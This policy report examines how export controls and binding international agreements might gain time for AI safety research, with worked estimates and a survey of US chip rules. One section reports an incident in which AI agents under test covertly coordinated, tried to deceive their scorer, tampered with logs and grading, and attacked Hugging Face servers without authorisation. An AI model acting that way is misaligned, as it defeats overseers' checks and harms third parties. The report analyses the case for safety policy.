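# International agreements and export controls as ways to gain time for AI safety research

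## What the two instruments are and why research time matters

Governments can use export controls and binding international agreements to gain time for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of AI chips, chipmaking machines, computing services or AI models to foreign buyers, or allows it only under licence. A binding agreement sets obligations between states and consequences for breaking them. Researchers do not yet know how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and competition between companies and between states may produce such systems before researchers find out how. Both instruments can provide research time, meaning extra time for safety work before AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

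### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of its weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers. Developers set the weights through an automated training process rather than by hand. The process adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output scores well, first at predicting text and later at completing tasks. The model's capabilities depend on the compute, algorithms and data that go into it.

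Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip running continuously at a million billion operations per second would take about 127 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips would take less than five days.

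Both instruments work largely through chips, because chips are the easiest to count and withhold of the things that make models better. Better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same compute, so a training run of a given size yields a stronger model each year. But they are hard for a government to control, since an algorithm can be emailed abroad or carried in somebody's head. Chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, which is why Scher and colleagues think outsiders could realistically track them. Anthropic, a leading US developer, describes compute as "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and gains from controls on them, but chips are easier to track and withhold whether or not its claim is right.

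### The alignment problem

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. This is difficult partly because of how developers make the models. A programmer can look for the line of code that causes a fault in ordinary software, but a trained model has no such lines. Researchers can link some patterns in the weights to particular inputs or outputs but, as Scher and colleagues stress, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or give it a goal by editing the weights. Developers instead shape behaviour indirectly, by rewarding output that scores well. If a model can earn the reward in a way they did not intend, training may strengthen that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking.

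People can catch many of a weak model's errors, but they will find it much harder to judge the work of a system that understands the subject better than they do. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet. Researchers still use the term in this sense, although President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

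An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how a model can depart from its developers' intentions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks for AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves). In each task, the agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. An oversight in the test's design made some of the tasks impossible. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

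OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate by creating folders in a shared store of software packages and using the folder names as messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not captured in the intended way. Large groups of agents therefore tried to deceive the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into, and others tried to tamper with logs or the grading itself. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

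The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's own security monitoring raised the alert only on 19 July, more than a week after the attack began. The attack was also pointless because the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. No one had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and in some of their reasoning they acknowledged the problem. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then fell back on the goal of finding a solution. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that attempts to probe the test environment became more frequent during the run and that training had reinforced them.

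This is good evidence that a leading developer could not reliably align its models in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the products the public uses, because the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR's team also spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this should reassure nobody. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. That prediction is conjecture, but his argument about the use of extra time is better supported. He writes that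 a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

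### Why developers who worry still hurry

Many people who build frontier models want that time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to the US think tank IFP. Pacing means limiting the speed of capability progress without stopping it, as a pause would. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They said they could not simply slow down themselves because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so unilaterally, as reported in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

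Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI developers to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. If the other slows down, a developer that races wins customers and perhaps a strategic advantage. If the other races, a developer that slows down falls behind and hardly reduces the danger, because its rival builds the risky system anyway. Each developer is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. States face the same incentives, and US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI.

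How well the comparison fits depends on what the players think they would gain by coming first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a view common among US policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins and can use the advantage strategically. A government that believes this faces the full dilemma. If it instead came to believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence could escape its builder's control, coming first would lose most of its appeal. The government would then gladly slow down if it were confident that others were doing the same, so its main problem would be whether it could trust them.

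### Automated AI research

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test their successors. This makes the shortage of time worse, because each generation of models can help produce the next one sooner. If a dangerous capability is 24 months away at today's speed and progress then doubles in speed, it is 12 months away, and safety research that still moves at a human pace has half as much time. AI may speed up safety research too, and companies are counting on that, but someone then has to judge whether the AI's safety work is sound, which is another form of the alignment problem. IFP adds that automation could reduce human oversight of the research, and that companies' monitoring methods could fall further behind their models' ability to evade them.

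The most direct measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Independent tests by the research group Epoch AI, which IFP cites, had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both results can be right, since METR looked later and saw data on unreleased models. Some acceleration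 at Anthropic seems likely, but its size is uncertain, as is how far it extends to messier work or to other companies.

Forecasts of full automation differ by years rather than decades. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028, according to IFP, while a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Treaties and export rules often take years to negotiate, write and enforce, so even the later date leaves governments little time.

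### Acting on a rival and agreeing with one

A state can impose an export control on a rival without the rival's consent. It needs its own laws and, where other countries make essential equipment, their help. If the control leaves the rival with fewer or worse chips, the rival can run fewer experiments and large training runs, so its models improve more slowly. The number of months by which it trails the leading country then grows, or at least shrinks more slowly. Developers in the leading country can use those months for safety work without being overtaken from abroad.

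Export controls do not require a state's own developers to slow down, and they leave competition among them unchanged. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that uses six months of the national lead for safety may therefore fall behind a domestic competitor. Controls can also restrict a state's own developers directly when they cover models as well as chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls.

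A binding agreement needs the consent of every party, and it restrains the state that proposes it too. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and forbids some kinds of AI research, and each would gather its own evidence on whether the other complies. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. In exchange, the agreement would slow the leading developers. The research time would then depend on whether the parties comply and on what countries outside the agreement do, rather than on one company's willingness to fall behind its competitors.

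Some joint undertakings are not binding in this sense. On the day of his executive order, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies, which he called "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because it is between a government and companies, it places no obligation on any other state.

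A dialogue between governments falls short for a different reason, which is that both sides can exchange research and warnings and still train larger models without breaking any promise. Before the US–Chinese talks on AI in September 2026, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two sides look for a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Such talks can help governments prepare for an agreement.

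A binding agreement can still be broken. No higher authority can force the United States or China to comply, and a state can leave a treaty. An obligation binds a great power to the extent that the other parties can detect a breach and penalize it. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt the forbidden project.

A government that has to choose must therefore ask how many months each instrument would gain, how likely it is to gain them, and what the country would give up. Under export controls, the country's own exporters lose some sales. An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, exposing some sensitive information to inspectors, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets.

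The hardest question is whether the time gained would be enough. Amodei thinks a year or two, well used, could make a large difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants coordination with China alongside continued export controls. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Export controls might protect much of the time researchers need if a year or two is enough. But if Lifland is right, no lead the US can now expect is long enough, and an agreement with China is probably necessary.

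## Counting the time each instrument can buy

The research time an instrument gains is the length of time by which it delays the first developer anywhere from reaching a dangerous level of capability, compared with governments doing nothing. Only the first developer counts, because a dangerous system is dangerous whoever built it. An export control that delays the country in second place therefore gains no research time by itself. It lets the leader wait with less risk of being overtaken, and safety researchers get extra time only if the leader does wait.

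### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that at today's speed the leading country would reach a dangerous level of AI capability in 24 months and its rival in 32, a lead of 8 months. If export controls cut the rival's speed by 20%, the rival needs 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40 months, and the lead grows to 16 months. The controls alone give the leader's safety researchers no more time, because the leader still reaches that level in month 24. If the leader chooses to wait, it can gain up to 16 months of research time before the rival overtakes it. It could have waited 8 months without the controls, so the controls add 8 months.

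An agreement that halves both countries' speeds moves the leader's date from month 24 to month 48 and the rival's from month 32 to month 64. The leader does not have to decide separately to wait, because it has already agreed to slow down.

Agreements take time to negotiate, and development continues in the meantime. If this one takes 12 months to enter into force, the leader covers half the distance at full speed and the other half at half speed, and arrives at month 36. If progress is twice as fast during those 12 months, the leader covers the whole distance by the time the agreement starts, and the agreement gains no time.

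| Case | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Research time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, no agreement | Month 24 | Month 32 | 0 |
| Controls, leader does not wait | Month 24 | Month 40 | 0 |
| Controls, leader spends its whole lead | Month 40 | Month 40 | 16 months |
| Agreement at once | Month 48 | Month 64 | 24 months |
| Agreement after 12 months | Month 36 | Month 52 | 12 months |
| Agreement after 12 months, progress doubles meanwhile | Month 12 | Month 28 | 0 |

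The agreement rows follow one formula. Let D be the leader's distance from the dangerous level, in months of work at today's speed, and T the number of months before the agreement enters into force. Let a be the speed of progress without the agreement and s the speed under it, both as multiples of today's speed. Then

gain = (D − aT) × (1/s − 1/a).

The first bracket is the work left when the agreement starts, and the second is the extra time each month's worth of work takes under the agreement. Starting the agreement later and faster progress beforehand both shrink the first bracket. For example, if progress runs at one and a half times today's speed, only 6 months' worth of work is left after a year, and an agreement that starts then and holds the leader to half of today's speed gains 8 months.

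On these numbers, a leader that used its whole lead to wait would gain more time than it would from an agreement that took a year to arrive. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a leader would wait. It also depends on whether controls can slow a rival by as much as 20%, which takes more than a 20% cut in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Extra chips help less than proportionally because researchers cannot run every step of their work in parallel. The estimated speedup is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relation held for cuts, controls would have to remove about 36% of a rival's compute to slow its research by 20%.

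### Whether a leader would wait

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this use of a lead "burning" it. Its great advantage is that one cautious developer or country can do it without others' consent. But the leader gains only as much time as it is ahead, which may be very little if everyone is racing, even if they are racing for a lead to burn later.

The example shows why racing first does not help much. If the leader speeds up by 20% to widen its lead, it arrives at month 20 instead of month 24, and its lead over the slowed rival grows from 16 months to 20. But it still cannot wait beyond month 40, when the rival arrives, so it has only exchanged four months of ordinary development for four more months of waiting. The exchange could be worthwhile if safety work is more productive on models close to the dangerous level. However, the leader would have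 to stop just when its next model is likely to bring the greatest advantage, and export controls do not require it to stop.

Parrack warns that China could also erase much or all of the US lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, or by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. A leader that races ahead with poor security may therefore speed up its rival as well as itself.

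Parrack is nevertheless more hopeful than Carlsmith that the United States has room to slow down. He puts its advantage in total AI compute at about nine to one, and argues that it could therefore devote more compute to research than China, keep or even widen its lead, and still have plenty left for safety and security. He adds that haste also wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might slow the country little or not at all. This is a good answer to the fear that any slowdown would give China the lead. It does less to show that a slowdown would happen, because no single company controls the country's compute and each has domestic competitors.

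Because of those competitors, a company acting alone can use only part of its country's lead. Suppose three US companies are 24, 26 and 27 months from the dangerous level and the nearest Chinese company is 32 months from it. If the first company waits, the second arrives at month 26. The world has gained two months, and the first company would lose more business by waiting longer without gaining any more time for safety. The US could use its full eight-month lead only if all three companies waited, which competitors are unlikely to do without a law or an enforceable deal. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about domestic regulation, because states already have the means to regulate their own companies.

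### Estimates by who stops

Published estimates of the time gained by stopping AI development depend on who keeps going, because the gain lasts only until the nearest remaining developer catches up. If one US company stops, the gain is at most a few months, going by Amodei's remark that US frontier companies are rarely further apart than that.

If the whole United States stops, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in around six months. In October 2026, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan also put the US lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If the United States and China both stop but do not enforce the stop elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years, about four times as long as if the United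 States stopped alone.

If everyone stops, no outsider can limit the pause, so it lasts as long as the parties keep to it. Scher and colleagues envision a pause lasting decades. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project had proposed a broad slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040.

The estimates for partial stops are less certain than they look. They measure how far behind the next developer is now, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence. Over several years, a follower could close the gap or fall further behind. Followers that learn by distillation might also slow down once the leader stopped, because they would have less to copy. The two-country estimate probably understates how much time a determined coalition could gain. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and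 China together could persuade nearly all other states to join and hold back the rest, in which case the limit of a couple of years would no longer apply.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is a real case of one company slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. He writes that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026),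 Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay moves the date on which dangerous capabilities arrive by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run gains only a few days because its research continues. Its staff and existing models can still look for better algorithms and run smaller experiments, and whatever they find will improve the delayed run. The main loss is that the new model will start helping with research six weeks later. Until then, researchers have to use the previous model, which is only a little worse.

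If the new model would make research 6% faster (an illustrative figure, not one from the AI Futures Project), going without it for 42 days would set research back by roughly 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost the full 42 days. The loss would also be much closer to six weeks if the delayed model were the first dangerous one.

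Despite its small effect on the wider timetable, the delay gives Anthropic six more weeks for its stated purpose of making one model safer and better guarded. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between large training runs. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, although another reader replied that a false public claim would invite whistleblowers.

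A slowdown has more effect if it recurs. In the same essay, Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

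Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Each delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to every new AI model, but shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model during each one. Even the sum of the 14-day waits would be modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which dismisses the offer as inadequate, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will be needed once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. As Gould and Bostock point out, none of this approaches the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide.

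The exact numbers of days are not very reliable. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model to allow for research skills that are hard to train, such as judging whether a good test score reflects anything of real value. In this variant, AI reaches the level of top experts in February 2029 if that kind of judgement improves slowly, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as the original model assumes. This one uncertain assumption moves the date by 20 months. The order of the results is more reliable than their size. Delaying one training run while research continues will gain the least time, a repeated wait will gain more, and stopping the research will gain the most.

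### Faster progress shrinks the estimates

All these counts assume a speed of progress, and that speed seems to be rising. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which has since grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

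According to Bot Mutiny, METR gets a lower figure of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one can still argue from released models alone that the rate has hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the case for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. A government relying on public information would therefore notice an acceleration late.

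A company's own warnings may also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If the leader and the rival in the worked example both double their speed, the leader arrives at month 12 and the rival at month 16. The lead shrinks from eight months to four, although the ratio of their speeds is unchanged. Controls that cut the rival's speed by 20% now move its arrival to month 20, so the leader can wait at most eight months instead of sixteen. If only the leader speeds up, it arrives at month 12 while the slowed rival still arrives at month 40. The lead grows to 28 months, but the leader must decide a year earlier whether to use it.

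METR's evidence comes mostly from one company, so it cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Parrack gives a reason to expect controls to matter more as research becomes automated. A country with more chips can then run more automated researchers as well as more experiments, so compute will increasingly replace skilled staff. If so, a given cut in a rival's chips would slow the rival by more than the square-root relation suggests.

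Acceleration is worse for agreements, because negotiations do not speed up when AI progress does. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Shortly after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the new forecast is right, an agreement that takes two years to negotiate will enter into force after AI has taken over the research it was meant to slow.

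## Setting up export controls and closing their gaps

Specialised machines make AI chips, data centres house them, and developers use the data centres to train models that customers reach over the internet. The United States has restricted exports at each of these stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It judges some applications case by case and applies a presumption of denial to others, which means it will refuse them unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception.

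During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members kept common lists of goods they would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* credits CoCom with slowing Soviet access to technology and calls for a successor for AI and chips. The chip industry suits such controls because so few companies can do the most advanced work. Chung argues that the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together control virtually every critical point in the supply chain.

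The present controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips, the machines that make them and computers containing them. BIS revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision extended the licence requirement for advanced chips, with a presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

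### Chipmaking machines

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government licenses their export, and ASML has never delivered one to China. US companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make other machines that an advanced chip factory needs, and BIS licenses their export.

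ASML also sells deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which use longer-wavelength light. A factory can print fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. According to Chung, the controls keep the best of these machines out of China but allow older ones if the buyer does not use them for chips of the 14-nanometre generation or later. He reports that some industry experts think the older machines can make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which belong to the more advanced 7-nanometre generation.

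A seller cannot easily check how a factory uses a machine after delivery. Chung therefore proposes a countrywide ban on all immersion machines that can make chips below 20 nanometres. This would be easier to enforce because officials would no longer have to determine what each machine was for. But ASML would lose sales to factories that make ordinary chips, so the Dutch government would have to accept a loss to support a mainly American policy.

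### Finished chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main licensing threshold of 4,800.

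A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just short of it. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia made versions of its best chips with slower connections for China. In 2023, BIS dropped that condition and added a second test, performance density, which measures a chip's TPP relative to its area. The National Law Review explains that this prevents buyers from getting round the limit by using a larger number of small chips in an equally powerful combination.

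These chips are made in Taiwan, but the US can still restrict their sale under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain foreign goods made with US technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. Neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States, but TSMC's factory uses US machines and software, so TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip if it exceeds the threshold. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because it could not keep its most advanced factories running without American equipment and support.

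The rule still depends on the factory knowing its customer. Chung writes that TSMC supplied Huawei with millions of advanced chips because of a basic compliance failure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can rule this out, for example because BIS has approved the designer. In April 2026, BIS extended a deadline in this scheme to 31 December to give designers more time to apply for approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

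The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025, the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, but that summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP ceiling is more than four times the licensing threshold, and the H200 falls under it.

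Under the new policy, a supplier may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and it must not divert factory capacity from American orders, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Chips made abroad must first pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. China's government then discouraged its own developers from buying the H200 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

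Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes the problem behind these reversals in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. China is both the best customer of US technology companies and their biggest threat. Controls that are too loose let China get the technology, while controls that are too strict cost the companies revenue they need to develop their next products and lead buyers to turn to foreign alternatives. Chung replies that selling chips does not keep China dependent for long, because the Chinese government will build a domestic industry regardless and the chips stay in Chinese data centres permanently. Reinsch's argument matters more over a decade or longer, but Chung's is stronger for a government that wants a few years of research time, because chips sold now will be in use during those years.

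### Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country that faces few restrictions and send them on to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as the central figure. The range is wide because the trade is secret, and the estimate predates the latest rules. A single intermediary can handle a large volume. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

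BIS keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of companies that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Chung complains that new front companies appear faster than officials can list the old ones. In 2025, BIS tried to solve this by automatically extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. It soon suspended the new rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is renewed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Chung explains that the suspension was part of a trade deal in which China suspended its controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The deal shows that a government can trade away a control for something unrelated to AI, which makes it hard to count on the time the control was supposed to gain.

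A Chinese company can also try to buy chips openly through a subsidiary abroad. BIS has required a licence for such sales since November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, but exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the buyer is. Exporters therefore have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

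Better technology could make smuggling easier to detect. A chip can send a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message must come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot shorten the delay to make a chip appear closer. The exporter would therefore learn that a chip was no longer where its licence required, although the method would not prevent theft.

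### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chung cites reports that the Chinese company iFlytek and parts of Shenzhen University used restricted chips through intermediaries on Amazon's cloud service. Rentals in Southeast Asia were a particular concern, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

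On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule to close this gap. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", the new federal term for AI. The rule restricts the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12,000,000 TPP across a single data centre or a group of linked ones.

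That is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, which together perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at their full rated speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If so, a customer just under the threshold could repeat the run in about two months at full speed, or five months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Frontier developers now use far more compute than that, so the rule should make it hard to rent enough for a frontier model, but it would still allow smaller models and a good deal of research. A customer might also spread its experiments over several unlinked data centres. Spreading a single training run across them would be riskier, because the constant exchange of data could make the data centres count as linked.

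The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Foreign-made goods containing a small share of US parts are often exempt from US controls, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here. The rule's weak point is that it requires knowledge, and a tenant that hides its owner behind front companies may deceive an honest operator. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly operators check their customers.

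The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS may still change the threshold.

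Chung sees rented computing as both a gap in export controls and part of the solution. He would rather have US companies rent computing power to Chinese customers than sell them chips, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer, but a seller cannot recall a chip. This is a sensible way to gain research time as long as the United States is willing to cut customers off when it matters, since until then they can train models on rented chips as well as on their own.

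### Controls on models

The US government first planned to control models through their weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the listing.

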